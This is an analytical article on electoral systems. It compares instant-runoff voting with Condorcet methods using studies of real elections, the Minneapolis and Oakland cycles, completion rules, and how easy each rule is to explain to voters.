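Round totals alone can sometimes make it look very unlikely that instant-runoff voting failed to elect the Condorcet winner. For example, Hutchinson and Mohamud report that in New York's eleven-candidate Democratic primary for mayor in June 2025, Zohran Mamdani had 44% of first choices and Andrew Cuomo 37%, and Mamdani won the final round by 56% to 44%. Mamdani therefore beat Cuomo head-to-head, and 95% of voters ranked at least one of the two.

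Mamdani was almost certainly the Condorcet winner, because none of the other nine candidates was likely to have beaten him head to head. He was first on 44% of the ballots, so more than 44% would have had to rank the rival above him. Only about 20% of voters put someone other than Mamdani or Cuomo first. Even if all of them preferred the same rival to Mamdani, that rival would also have needed about two thirds of Cuomo's supporters. It is unlikely that so many of them ranked the same rival, because fewer voters ranked more than one candidate in the districts where Cuomo had the most first choices. Mamdani was also the plurality leader, so all three rules would probably have chosen him.

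Early returns from the November 2026 race for county chair in Multnomah County, Oregon, allow a similar check. Shannon Singleton beat Julia Brim-Edwards in the final round, so only Sharon Meieran, who came third, could have been a Condorcet winner whom IRV failed to elect. To beat Singleton, Meieran had to make up 57,018 ballots from Brim-Edwards's voters. At least 82% of those voters would have had to rank Meieran above Singleton, even if none of the rest ranked Singleton. IRV very probably elected the Condorcet winner there too. Alaska's contest for governor that month is not a useful test, because the winner had a majority of first choices.

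### Australia and other places

Australia has more contests among several organized parties than the United States does. The law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos examined almost 200 IRV races outside the United States and the existing American studies. In his summary on the Election Law Blog, he writes that IRV "almost always elects the Condorcet winner" and that such a candidate almost always exists. He concludes that this should ease the worry that candidates without majority support often win.

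Todd and Volić later used a larger Australian set that Stephanopoulos supplied. It contains 328 elections: the 2021 mayoral races in New South Wales, that state's legislative elections from 2015 to 2023, and Victoria's from 2018 to 2022. All 328 had a Condorcet winner. McCune and Wilson studied nearly the same set, with 325 elections, and found that IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in the 2021 race for mayor of Hunters Hill, a municipality in New South Wales. They were checking whether IRV ever elects the weakest of the last three candidates, and Hunters Hill came up because its winner was weakest on one of their measures. Their search could have missed other failures, so the Australian failure rate is at least one in 325, or 0.3%.

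IRV's highest rate of missing the Condorcet winner in public elections comes mostly from multi-seat contests, which it was not designed for. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation (2023)* covers 1,171 elections, of which only 132 filled a single seat. Thirteen of the 1,171 had no Condorcet winner. In the other 1,158, IRV missed the Condorcet winner 59 times, or 5.1%. In 52 of those 59 elections, it did so however many rankings the researchers kept on each ballot, and in the other seven it did so on full-length ballots but not on some shorter ones.

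Most of these ballots were cast to fill several seats. In such elections a party often runs several candidates, as McCune and Wilson note about Scottish councils, so its supporters' first choices are split among candidates they like about equally. A popular candidate can then be ranked high by many voters but first by few, which leads to early elimination. Ballots for a single mayor are different, so the 5.1% figure is weak evidence about mayoral races.

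The 132 single-seat contests are the better guide, and they show that limiting the number of rankings can cause IRV to miss the Condorcet winner. When the researchers cut every ballot to two rankings, IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in four contests. With three rankings it failed in one, and with more it failed in none, although fewer contests had enough candidates to test longer ballots. Minneapolis allows three rankings and New York allows five. In 72 of the 182 contests in Graham-Squire and McCune's collection, the ballot limit kept voters from fully ranking the candidates.

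### The largest study

In a 2024–25 project, the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, a research group, studied about 4,000 real elections with ranked ballots. It believes the study is the largest of its kind. About 2,000 of the elections were political. The project's data site, Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data*, lists 567 American, 327 Australian and 1,128 Scottish political elections. *Why Mathematicians Love Ranked Choice Voting* (McCormick, 2025) reports that the team also generated more than 60 million simulated elections from an American survey of voters.

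The institute reports that IRV and Condorcet methods agree "an overwhelming amount of the time" in the real elections, so choosing between them "will make little practical difference". Its summary gives no percentage, and a single figure for the whole set would be hard to interpret because 56% of the political contests are Scottish and most of those filled several seats.

In the simulated elections, Condorcet methods came out slightly ahead, but the institute prefers IRV for what it calls logistical and pragmatic advantages. The agreement rate does not support that preference, because it favors neither rule. If the two rules choose the same winner 99 times in 100, a city's choice between them will rarely change who wins. The case for either has to rest on the remaining contests and on the practical differences in counting votes and explaining the result.

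The studies share researchers as well as ballots. David McCune is an author of the 182-contest paper, the study of weak winners and the institute's report, and Ismar Volić is an author of the institute's report and *BallotRank*. Agreement among the papers therefore carries less weight than their number suggests. The overlap is no reason to doubt the results, because the ballots are public and the pairwise arithmetic is simple to repeat.

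### Surveys, simulations and other rankings

Researchers have also generated artificial elections from existing data. According to Graham-Squire and McCune, Popov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of elections from American Psychological Association ballots and found that IRV hardly ever failed to elect the Condorcet winner. Other researchers used a survey taken before the 2015 election in the Austrian state of Styria and also found little sign of such failures.

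*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections (2022)* includes data from outside politics, such as the Tour de France and rankings of cities. Among the cases with a Condorcet winner, IRV picked that winner 94% of the time, compared with 93% for a runoff between the top two and 88% for plurality voting. On the city rankings alone, IRV's rate fell to 60% and plurality's to 46%. These rankings are not public elections, so the figures can't be used to predict how IRV would do in a race for mayor. They do show that IRV's high success rate in public elections is due in good part to those elections usually having one or two dominant candidates, since IRV misses the Condorcet winner far more often when the field is more even.

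Part of IRV's 99% agreement rate comes from contests in which any sensible rule would have picked the same person, as in New York's 2025 primary, so it helps to compare IRV with plurality. In the mixed collection, plurality missed the Condorcet winner in 12% of cases and IRV in 6%, so IRV avoided about half of plurality's misses. A simple runoff avoided nearly as many.

### What a low rate leaves open

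All these counts use only the preferences voters marked on their ballots. In the median American contest with three candidates, about 35% of voters rank only one, according to McCune and Wilson, who exclude lopsided races. If those voters had marked all the preferences they held, someone else could have been the Condorcet winner.

McCune and Wilson tested how blank rankings affect a related measure, the number of elections in which IRV elects the candidate with the least support under Bucklin voting. Bucklin voting adds second choices to first choices when nobody has a majority. To fill in the blanks, they assumed that voters who ranked only one candidate would have split their second choices in the same proportions as that candidate's other supporters. IRV elected such a candidate in two of 401 American elections and none of 325 Australian ones on the actual ballots, and in nine American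 and eleven Australian elections on the completed ballots. They do not report Condorcet failures on the completed ballots, but the increase suggests that a low rate of odd results partly reflects what voters left blank.

FairVote cites Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson (2026), who filled in exhausted ballots in more than 100 recent American elections under several models of voter preferences and concluded that doing so would be very unlikely to change who won. This supports the stability of IRV's winners but doesn't establish that they are Condorcet winners, since a rule can consistently choose the same candidate even when another would beat that candidate head-to-head.

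A failure rate also counts every contest equally. Graham-Squire and McCune consider failures a minor concern in practice, but they add that even one could have large consequences in an important enough election. Maine uses IRV to allocate its electoral votes for president, and a failure there would matter far more than one in a city council race. The Alaska failure decided a US House seat, though only for the few months until the next election.

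In November 2026, 20 winners for Congress and governor fell short of a majority. If all 20 contests had used IRV, and IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner 1.1% of the time, the expected number of failures would be 0.2, or about one in every four or five election years like 2026. At the top of the confidence interval it would be 0.8, or nearly one each such year. This assumes that the same candidates would have run and that voters would have behaved the same way, neither of which is certain.

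The same uncertainty affects every count from past ballots. The candidates in these records chose to run, campaigned and won endorsements under IRV, so a moderate who expected to finish third may have stayed out. Such a contest counts as a success for IRV because nobody on the ballot would have beaten the winner head-to-head.

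## What do Condorcet methods do when no candidate beats all the others?

The counts of how often instant-runoff voting (IRV) elects the Condorcet winner leave out a few contests that had no such winner. A city using a Condorcet method would have to fill those offices with a completion rule, a backup method for choosing a winner when no candidate beats all the others. Supporters of Condorcet methods have proposed many such rules, and the ballots from one Minneapolis council race produce three different winners, depending on the rule.

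### How a cycle arises

Foley and Maskin give an example with three groups of voters, relabeled here:

| | 35% of voters | 34% of voters | 31% of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | B | C |
| Second choice | B | C | A |
| Third choice | C | A | B |

A beats B by 66 to 34, B beats C by 69 to 31, and C beats A by 65 to 35. Every voter has a consistent ranking, but the results form a cycle because each majority consists of different people: the first and third groups prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Whichever candidate wins, about two thirds of voters prefer one particular rival.

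In this example, each candidate is the last choice of about a third of the electorate. If one of the three were nobody's last choice, there could be no cycle. The main theorem on cycles is based on this idea.

### Black's theorem

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles cannot occur when voters have single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be arranged on one line so that every voter likes candidates less and less as they get farther from the voter's favorite in either direction. For example, a voter whose favorite is on the far left ranks the center above the far right, while a voter whose favorite is in the center may put either side second.

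The theorem states that if the number of voters is odd, each voter ranks every candidate, and preferences are single-peaked, the Condorcet winner is the median voter's favorite.

1. Line the voters up from left to right by the position of their favorite candidate, and let C be the favorite of the voter in the middle.
2. Take any rival D to the right of C. A voter whose favorite is C, or anyone to the left of C, comes to C before D when moving right from that favorite, and so prefers C to D.
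3. These voters include the middle voter and everyone to the left, which is more than half. C therefore beats D.
4. The same argument with left and right exchanged shows that C beats every rival to the left.

Preferences stay single-peaked when a candidate drops out, so the theorem also applies to any three candidates taken alone. One of the three always beats the other two, so no three can form a cycle. McCune and Wilson point out that head-to-head results therefore rank all the candidates, from a Condorcet winner down to a Condorcet loser.

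The proof requires complete rankings, but real ballots are often truncated. Suppose 40 of 100 voters rank Left first, of whom 30 rank Center second and 10 rank nobody else. Another 20 rank Center first, with 15 choosing Right second and 5 choosing Left. The last 40 rank Right first, of whom 10 rank Center second and 30 rank nobody else. Left beats Center by 40 to 30, Center beats Right by 50 to 40, and Right beats Left by 55 to 45. This cycle can arise even if every voter's opinions are single-peaked, because some voters left rankings blank. If the 40 voters who ranked only one candidate had put Center second, Center would have beaten both rivals by 60 to 40.

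### How rare cycles are

If each voter picked one of the six possible rankings of three candidates at random, about 9% of large elections would have a cycle. Cycles are much rarer in real political elections. The first four rows below come from Todd and Volić, and the last from a study of national surveys.

| Collection | Contests | No Condorcet winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 2 | 0.4% |
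| Australia, 2015–2023 | 328 | 0 | 0% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 | 1.3% |
| Small internet polls | 22,309 | 5,884 | 26.4% |
| National election surveys, 59 countries | 253 | 1 | 0.4% |

The internet polls come from a free website where anybody can set up a ranked vote. Those that did have a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots. With so few voters, exact ties can also prevent any option from beating all the others, and many of the questions don't fit a left-right spectrum. The figure should worry clubs and committees more than cities. Most of the Scottish contests filled several seats, with an average of seven candidates.

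Foley and Maskin cite one exception among 155 contests in New South Wales, a mayoral race, but Todd and Volić find none in a larger set of Australian contests. The exception is probably Hunters Hill, which had a Condorcet winner but did not elect that candidate.

Surveys provide the broadest evidence. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used post-election polls covering 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections between 1996 and 2021. About 1,700 respondents per election rated up to nine parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, treated equal ratings as indifference, and compared every pair of parties or candidates.

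They found one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for underrepresented groups of voters. They redrew each sample 10,000 times to see how far chance might be hiding cycles. With the weighting, Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of the redrawn samples for Peru. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, no redrawn sample had a cycle. They also checked for cycles below the winner and found them in five of the 8,099 sets of three parties.

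Close results do not make cycles much more likely. In the Dutch survey of 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the GreenLeft party by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would produce a cycle, but only voters who rank GreenLeft first, the VVD second and D66 last would push both results that way, and just 50 of the 938 respondents ranked the parties in that order. Most people who like GreenLeft do not prefer conservatives to centrists. Barbaro and Kurella conclude that preferences need only be roughly single-peaked for cycles to be unlikely, with the middle option ranked last less often than the others.

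Their evidence is limited to national parties and presidential candidates, whom voters can easily place from left to right, and it rests on ratings given to interviewers. Earlier work they review suggests cycles in two national elections, Denmark's in 1994 and the American presidential election of 2016. Both documented cycles in American ranked ballots come from local races, where party lines are weaker: the 2021 race for the Ward 2 seat on the Minneapolis city council and a 2022 race for a seat on the Oakland school board.

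Voters in Minneapolis and Oakland did not agree on a middle candidate. In Minneapolis, each of the last three candidates was placed behind the other two on at least 19% of ballots, and in Oakland on at least 20%. By contrast, in Burlington in 2009 and Alaska in August 2022, fewer than one ballot in ten put the Condorcet winner behind both main rivals.

### The Minneapolis ballots

Ward 2 had five candidates. Tom Anderson and Yusra Arab ran as members of the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party, Minnesota's Democrats, Cam Gordon was the Green incumbent, Robin Wonsley Worlobah was a Democratic Socialist and Guy Gaskin a Republican. Anderson and Gaskin went out early. Graham-Squire and McCune print the ballots as they stood with three candidates left:

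| First among the three | Next: Arab | Next: Gordon | Next: Worlobah | Neither of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | – | 908 | 756 | 1,572 | 3,236 |
| Worlobah | 1,088 | 1,299 | – | 492 | 2,879 |
| Gordon | 801 | – | 1,177 | 822 | 2,800 |

IRV eliminated Gordon, and Worlobah beat Arab by 19 votes. Adding up the same ballots for each pair gives the cycle:

| Result | For the winner | For the loser | Margin | No preference |
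|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab beats Gordon | 4,324 | 4,099 | 225 | 492 |
| Gordon beats Worlobah | 3,708 | 3,635 | 73 | 1,572 |
| Worlobah beats Arab | 4,056 | 4,037 | 19 | 822 |

*The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (McCune and McCune, 2021) identifies the Ward 2 race as the first known American political election without a Condorcet winner, and argues that Worlobah, Arab and Gordon each had a fair claim to the seat. Worlobah had the most first choices among all five candidates and won the official count. Arab had the best average ranking. Gordon beat Worlobah head to head.

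Small changes in the votes would have removed the cycle. If the 822 voters who ranked Gordon but neither of the others had favored Arab over Worlobah by 20 votes, Arab would have beaten everyone. If the 1,572 who ranked only Arab among the three had favored Worlobah over Gordon by 74, Worlobah would have. Minneapolis let voters rank only three of the five candidates, and McCune (2023), in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, suggests that the cycle might have disappeared with longer ballots. The cycle also depended on two of the ward's eleven precincts, since Arab beat both opponents in the other nine, though the margin over Worlobah was only 12 votes.

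### Rules that compare the size of defeats

Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest. Ranked pairs goes through the head-to-head results from strongest to weakest and accepts each one unless it would create a cycle with those already accepted (*p-orderings*, 2025). The accepted results rank all the candidates, and the top one wins.

Schulze's method compares candidates using chains of victories, called paths. If A beats B and B beats C, there is a path from A to C. A path is as strong as its weakest victory. A candidate wins if the strongest path from that candidate to each rival is at least as strong as the strongest path back.

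With three candidates and no ties, all three methods elect the same candidate. A cycle then contains three defeats, and each method in effect ignores the weakest and elects the candidate who suffered it. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) proposes stating the rule this way for elections with four or five finalists: elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the candidate with the smallest loss.

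With four candidates, the methods can elect different people. This happens if we add to Foley and Maskin's example a candidate D whom 49% of each group rank first and 51% rank last. D loses to A, B and C by two points each, while each of the others loses to someone by at least 30 points. Minimax therefore elects D, who loses to everybody and is the last choice of a majority. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method cannot do that, because a candidate with no victories always finishes last under ranked pairs and has no path to anyone under Schulze's method. Such cases are hard to find in practice. In Todd and Volić's 16 real elections without a Condorcet winner, all three methods chose the same person in 14, and minimax ended in a tie in the other two.

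A more practical difficulty is that the "smallest" defeat can be measured by its margin or by the number of votes on the winning side. When every voter ranks every candidate, the two measures always put the defeats in the same order, since the votes for each pair add up to the whole electorate. The orders can differ when some voters leave candidates unranked. In Minneapolis, the smallest defeat by margin is Arab's loss to Worlobah, by 19 votes, so minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's method all elect Arab. The smallest by winning votes is Worlobah's loss to Gordon, with 3,708 votes for Gordon, so under that measure all three methods elect Worlobah.

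Worlobah does better under winning votes because nearly half of Arab's supporters ranked neither of the other two candidates. This kept down the number of votes for Gordon over Worlobah without narrowing Gordon's lead. Both measures can be defended. Margins treat a voter who leaves a pair unranked as neutral. Winning votes count the voters who objected to the result on their ballots, and the fewest objected to Worlobah.

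Todd and Volić list Worlobah as the winner under all three methods and do not discuss the choice of measure. But their own full-ballot margins would elect Arab. Those margins match the ones above, except that Worlobah's lead over Arab is 15.

### Rules that use points

Black's rule falls back on the Borda count. With three candidates, each ballot gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third, and the candidate with the most points wins. Baldwin's rule, which Foley and Maskin have promoted under the name "total vote runoff", drops the candidate with the lowest Borda total and then checks again for a Condorcet winner among the rest. In Foley and Maskin's example above, Black's rule elects B, whose Borda total is slightly higher than A's. Baldwin's rule drops C and elects A, as minimax does.

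Both need a rule for how many points to give candidates a voter leaves out. McCune and Wilson compare three conventions for a ballot that ranks only one of three candidates. The two unranked candidates each get nothing, half a point (the average of second and third place) or a full point. The Minneapolis totals are as follows.

| Points for each unranked candidate | Arab | Gordon | Worlobah | Black's rule elects | Baldwin's rule elects |
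|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,361 | 7,807 | 7,691 | Arab | Arab |
| ½ | 9,018 | 8,839 | 8,888 | Arab | Worlobah |
| 1 | 9,675 | 9,871 | 10,085 | Worlobah | Gordon |

Under Baldwin's rule, each convention drops a different candidate and so produces a different winner. Foley and Maskin divide the points equally among unranked candidates when they work through the Alaska ballots. This is the convention in the half-point row, which would elect Worlobah.

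A good reason to prefer half points is that a candidate's total then depends only on head-to-head margins, so a Condorcet winner is as safe from elimination as under Marquette's count. Zero points don't protect a Condorcet winner in this way. Suppose that 35 of 100 voters put A first, 35 put B first and 30 put C first. Seven of A's voters and seven of B's rank C second, and the rest rank nobody else. C's voters split evenly between A and B for second place. C beats each rival by 37 to 35 but has only 74 points, while A and B have 85 each. A law that used zero points would therefore have to look for a Condorcet winner before eliminating anyone, as Foley and Maskin's version does.

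### Rules that keep the elimination rounds

Bristow-Johnson recommends bottom-two runoff, an idea he credits to Rob LeGrand. The count proceeds like IRV, except that in each round the two candidates with the fewest votes are compared head to head and the loser is eliminated. A Condorcet winner never loses such a contest, so they always win the election. When there is a cycle, the same procedure still produces a winner, so the method needs no separate completion rule.

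In Minneapolis, Worlobah and Gordon were the bottom two of the last three candidates. Gordon beat Worlobah and then lost to Arab. Bottom-two runoff always settles a three-way cycle in favor of the candidate who has the most ballots at that stage. The one candidate who would beat this leader loses to the third candidate in the contest between the bottom two, and is eliminated.

The remaining option is to run IRV when there is no Condorcet winner. In Minneapolis, that elects Worlobah, who actually won. It also keeps IRV's sensitivity to the order of elimination. Gordon trailed Worlobah by only 79 ballots when he was eliminated. If 80 of the voters who ranked Arab first and Gordon second had swapped the two, Worlobah would have been eliminated instead, and Arab would have won with fewer first-choice votes than before.

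### The same rules in Oakland

The Oakland race had three candidates besides write-ins, and voters could rank all of them, although 30% marked only one. In McCune's table of the ballots, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 12,421 to 12,165, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 12,352 to 11,753, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 11,370 to 11,322. IRV elects Hutchinson, although a counting error at first gave the seat to Resnick.

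Applying each rule to these ballots and to the three Minneapolis finalists gives the following winners.

| Rule | Minneapolis, 2021 | Oakland, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax, ranked pairs or Schulze, by margin | Arab | Hutchinson |
| Minimax, ranked pairs or Schulze, by winning votes | Worlobah | Hutchinson |
| Black, 0 or ½ point | Arab | Resnick |
| Black, 1 point | Worlobah | Hutchinson |
| Baldwin, 0 points | Arab | Hutchinson |
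| Baldwin, ½ point | Worlobah | Hutchinson |
| Baldwin, 1 point | Gordon | Manigo |
| Bottom-two runoff | Arab | Resnick |
| IRV as a fallback | Worlobah | Hutchinson |

Oakland is the easier case because Hutchinson's only defeat was by 48 votes, the smallest of the three by either measure, and most of the rules elect him. Resnick wins under bottom-two runoff and usually under Black's rule because he had 1,788 more first choices than anyone else. In *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, a 2025 paper that tests several ways of scoring truncated ballots, four variants elect Resnick in Oakland and another elects Hutchinson. All the variants elect Arab on the full five-candidate ballots from Minneapolis.

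### Does the choice of rule matter?

Foley and Maskin think the choice of rule for these cases is not particularly crucial, except as a defense against insincere voting. Maskin and a colleague, Robinette, designed a rule for that purpose. The rarity of such cases supports Foley and Maskin's view. Among 185 American contests in which nobody had a majority of first choices, they count two without a Condorcet winner, about 1.1%. At that rate, a city that holds ten contests without a first-choice majority every four years could expect a cycle about once in 37 years.

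This defense creates a problem for Condorcet's supporters, because IRV's rate of Condorcet failures in Graham-Squire and McCune's American contests is also 1.1%. If cycles are too rare to worry about, it is hard to argue that Condorcet failures are common enough to justify changing the law. Advocates can reply that the two events differ in kind. In Burlington and Alaska, one candidate beat every rival head-to-head and still lost the office, while in Minneapolis and Oakland no such candidate existed and no rule could have satisfied every majority. That distinction is fair, but it concerns how bad each event is rather than how rare.

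Cycles are rare, but a law still needs to say exactly how to resolve them. If a law had told officials to elect the candidate with "the smallest loss", a Minneapolis court would have had to decide between Arab and Worlobah, because each side could have cited a reasonable reading. Gordon could also have made a case under a law that prescribed Baldwin's rule without fixing the points for unranked candidates. A precise law can be short, as Bristow-Johnson's model statute for bottom-two runoff shows. It treats unranked candidates as below every ranked one, and if the two candidates in a runoff tie, it eliminates the one with fewer votes in that round.

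In a place that already uses IRV, keeping it as the fallback clearly helps, because officials don't have to defend an unfamiliar formula when no candidate beats all the others. Among the American single-winner contests with known trouble, a law that elects the Condorcet winner and otherwise uses IRV would have changed the winners in Burlington and Alaska. It would have left the results as they were in Minneapolis and Oakland, where the fallback would have decided the outcome. Legislators who distrust elimination rounds altogether have less reason to accept this law. For them, the easiest alternative to apply is to elect the candidate with the smallest loss by margin, which in both Minneapolis and Oakland is the candidate whose one defeat was by fewer than 50 votes.

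## Which rule is easier to explain to voters?

Supporters of instant-runoff voting (IRV) prefer it to Condorcet methods partly because they consider it simpler, since Condorcet methods need a completion rule. "Simple" can mean that voters find the ballot easy to mark, that an official can state the rule briefly, or that people can follow why a particular candidate won. IRV's ballot is no easier to mark, and its rule is modestly easier to state. Condorcet results are usually at least as easy to explain.

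### Marking the ballot

Both counts can use the same ballot, so research on how people cope with ranking in IRV elections applies to both. Most voters say they cope well. *The Voting Experience*, a review by the Washington think tank New America, collects surveys going back to San Francisco's first IRV election in 2004. Griffiths (2026), in *SurveyUSA*, reports a poll of 542 likely and actual voters in Washington, DC, which first used ranked ballots in June 2026.

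| Voters surveyed | How well they say they understand RCV | Share |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2004 | "fairly well" or "perfectly well" | 86% |
| San Francisco, 2005 | "fairly well" or "perfectly well" | 87% |
| Minneapolis, 2009 | "fairly well" or "perfectly well" | 90% |
| New York City, 2021 | extremely or very well | 79% |
| Washington, DC, 2026 | extremely or very well | 71% |

FairVote, which campaigns for IRV, first published the Washington poll. In it, 78% of respondents called the ballot simple to complete and 15% called it difficult. Independent Voter News' *9-in-10 Portlanders Understood How to Fill Out Their Ranked Choice Ballot* describes an exit poll in Portland, Oregon, that had a similar result.

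Voters find a single-choice ballot somewhat easier. According to New America, Donovan, Tolbert and Gracey found that 61% of voters in IRV cities called the voting instructions "very easy" to understand, compared with 73% in plurality cities. Among older voters, 19% in IRV cities and 28% in plurality cities said they understood the instructions very well. Joseph Coll also found that older voters reported more difficulty with ranking but were more likely than younger voters to complete their ballots correctly, so reported difficulty is an imperfect guide to how well people use the ballot.

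Ballot data mostly confirm that people can rank candidates. In most of the places studied, the share of ballots without a valid vote stayed about the same or fell after they adopted IRV. In Minneapolis, a partial exception, voters spoiled and had to exchange 4% of ballots in 2013, up from 1% in 2005 under plurality voting. In Jason Maloy's simulated elections, people using more complex ballots broke at least one instruction more often, but they were no more likely to void their vote.

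None of this shows that voters understand the count. Somebody who knows how to mark a first, second and third choice may honestly claim to understand RCV "very well" without knowing what officials do next. The Center for Civic Design's *Ballot design for proportional representation* (2026) describes one of the few tests of whether people understand how ballots are counted. Researchers asked 11 people in Connecticut and Pennsylvania to match several kinds of ballot with descriptions of the counting method, and about half got it right. Two people correctly matched ranking with a count in rounds, while two wrongly matched it with electing whoever has the most votes. The group was tiny and the contests filled several seats, so the result is a reason to be cautious about the surveys but can't show how many voters are confused.

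Longer explanations may not help much. The Electoral Reform Research Group's *Ranked Choice Voting is an Acquired Taste* describes a national experiment in which people voted by both the single-choice and the ranked-choice (RCV) method and then rated them. Some people, chosen at random, received a longer description of how votes transfer. New America reports on an experiment by David Kimball and Joseph Anthony that fits this design. More than 70% of participants rated both methods equally easy to use, the single-choice ballot had the higher average rating, and the longer descriptions made no significant difference to the ratings for RCV. In another experiment, by Crowder-Meyer, Gadarian and Trounstine, however, a short practice session made people significantly more likely to understand how RCV elections work.

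Nobody appears to have run comparable studies of a Condorcet count. Foley and Maskin list among their unanswered questions whether voters who learned about Condorcet voting would embrace it and how much the completion rule would affect public acceptance.

### Stating the rule

*Why use ranked choice voting over Condorcet voting* (2017), a post by the online voting service OpaVote, argues that IRV is the shorter rule to explain. It has one paragraph on the IRV count and, by its own tally, ten on the Condorcet count. OpaVote recommends IRV to most organizations because their members will want to know how the winner won, especially after a close or bitter contest. It still calls Condorcet the better method "in a pure mathematical sense" and recommends it for voters who are comfortable with mathematics, such as a math team choosing its president.

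The tally exaggerates the difference, because the Condorcet rule itself takes up only a sentence or two. About half of the Condorcet paragraphs explain how to read a five-by-five table from a poll on flavors, and three more deal with cycles. For IRV, OpaVote links to an example instead of working through one. OpaVote also admits that its argument could be used against IRV, since plurality voting is easier to understand than either method. It responds that IRV combines good outcomes with an easy count, which is a judgment about how much accuracy to trade for simplicity.

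In *Why I Prefer IRV to Condorcet*, an essay hosted by FairVote, Greg Dennis (2008) grants that the basic Condorcet idea may sound simpler than IRV at first. But he argues that any usable version needs a backup plan for when a cycle leaves no candidate who beats every other head-to-head, and that the proposed plans are harder to explain. His example is Schwartz Sequential Dropping, a close relative of Schulze's method. Dennis also argues that IRV resembles the runoffs voters already know. Americans hold runoffs in many elections, most countries use them to elect presidents, and IRV does the same job with one ballot.

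Advocates of Condorcet methods answer that the principle fits in one sentence. Social Impact Review's *How Consensus Choice Voting Could Strengthen U.S. Democracy* states it as electing the candidate a majority prefers to each opponent head-to-head. "Consensus choice" is a newer name for Condorcet voting that replaces a French surname with a description. According to Independent Voter News' *Beyond Ranked Choice Voting* (2025), the reform group Better Choices uses a similar "consensus" label for a Condorcet count of ranked ballots.

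The undated essay *Is Condorcet Voting Too Complicated?* argues that eighth-graders could learn to build a pairwise table with moderate effort and that average high-school juniors could learn to resolve a cycle. It compares the rules to long division, which people trust even when a calculator does it for them. Dennis makes nearly the same point about IRV, comparing voters to drivers who don't know how the engine works. If both are right, a short rule matters mainly to the minority of voters who want to check how the method works, and to the legislators and journalists everyone else relies on.

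Other Condorcet supporters concede more. Condorcet.ca, a site that promotes ranked pairs, calls IRV "easy to describe, easy to understand, and easy to count" before listing its faults. The Equal Vote Coalition, an American reform group, accepts that ranked Condorcet methods are among the more complex single-winner rules to explain in detail, and that checking the software takes some expertise.

The statements below describe the rules in similar detail to show how large the gap in complexity is. They leave out ties and place unranked candidates below all ranked ones.

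| Rule | Statement | Words |
|---|---|---|
| IRV | Count every ballot for its highest-ranked candidate still in the race. Elect anyone with more than half; otherwise drop the candidate with the fewest ballots and count again. | 28 |
| Bottom-two runoff | Count every ballot for its highest-ranked candidate still in the race. Elect anyone with more than half; otherwise compare the bottom two head to head, drop the loser and count again. | 31 |
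| Minimax | Compare each pair of candidates by counting how many ballots rank one above the other. Elect the candidate who wins every comparison or, if nobody does, the one whose worst loss is by the fewest votes. | 36 |

Bottom-two runoff, the Condorcet method that Bristow-Johnson recommends, changes one step of IRV and adds three words. It still resembles a runoff and never needs a separate rule for cycles. This is the strongest reply to Dennis, whose argument depends on such a backup rule. However, voters have to accept two kinds of counting in each round.

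A Condorcet law that falls back on IRV can't be shorter than an IRV law, because it contains the whole IRV rule. It needs the first 22 words of the minimax statement plus all 28 words of the IRV statement. It may have practical merits, but its supporters can't claim that it is simpler than IRV.

The simplicity objection has real force against the longer Condorcet rules. The Equal Vote Coalition recommends a version of minimax that first narrows the field to a group of finalists who each beat everyone outside the group, then elects the finalist whose worst loss is smallest. In its example, there are five finalists, including Frank and Ben. Frank lost only one comparison, by 13 votes, and tied another. Ben lost three, by 3, 12 and 3 votes, but he wins because his worst loss was by 12 votes and Frank's was by 13. An official could state that rule correctly and still have trouble persuading Frank's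 supporters. Such cases will hardly ever occur in public elections, but opponents of a new law can raise them in every campaign.

### Explaining one result

A rule that takes more words to state may still produce results that take fewer words to explain. The Alaska special election of August 2022 allows a direct test, because IRV elected Mary Peltola and a Condorcet method would have elected Nick Begich. These are the shortest true explanations of each outcome, using the ballot counts by Graham-Squire and McCune:

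- **Why Peltola won under IRV:** Begich had the fewest first choices (53,810, against 75,787 for Peltola and 58,974 for Palin), so he went out. Of the other two, voters preferred Peltola to Palin by 91,265 to 86,044.
- **Why Begich would have won under a Condorcet method:** Voters preferred Begich to Peltola by 87,888 to 79,446, and to Palin by 101,217 to 63,621.

Explaining why Peltola won under instant-runoff takes five numbers, in two stages that readers must follow in order. Explaining why Begich would have won under a Condorcet method takes four numbers, which can come in any order. The word "majority" needs qualification in either explanation, because many voters ranked only one candidate. Peltola's final total was 48% of the ballots in these counts, and Begich's total against her was 47%.

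The difference grows with the number of candidates. If officials drop one candidate at a time and publish each round's totals, an IRV count with *m* candidates produces *m* totals in the first round, *m* − 1 in the next, and so on down to two, for *m*(*m* + 1)/2 − 1 in all. Explaining a Condorcet winner takes two totals for each of the winner's *m* − 1 rivals, or 2(*m* − 1) in all.

| Candidates | Totals in a full IRV account | Numbers that explain a Condorcet winner |
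|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 14 | 8 |
| 11 | 65 | 20 |

IRV officials can shorten their account of a count by dropping several hopeless candidates at once, as Burlington did in 2009. A Condorcet result can also be explained without the full pairwise table, because voters need only the figures that involve the winner. With five candidates, that is eight of the 20 figures. OpaVote's readers would have needed only the winner's row and column of its table.

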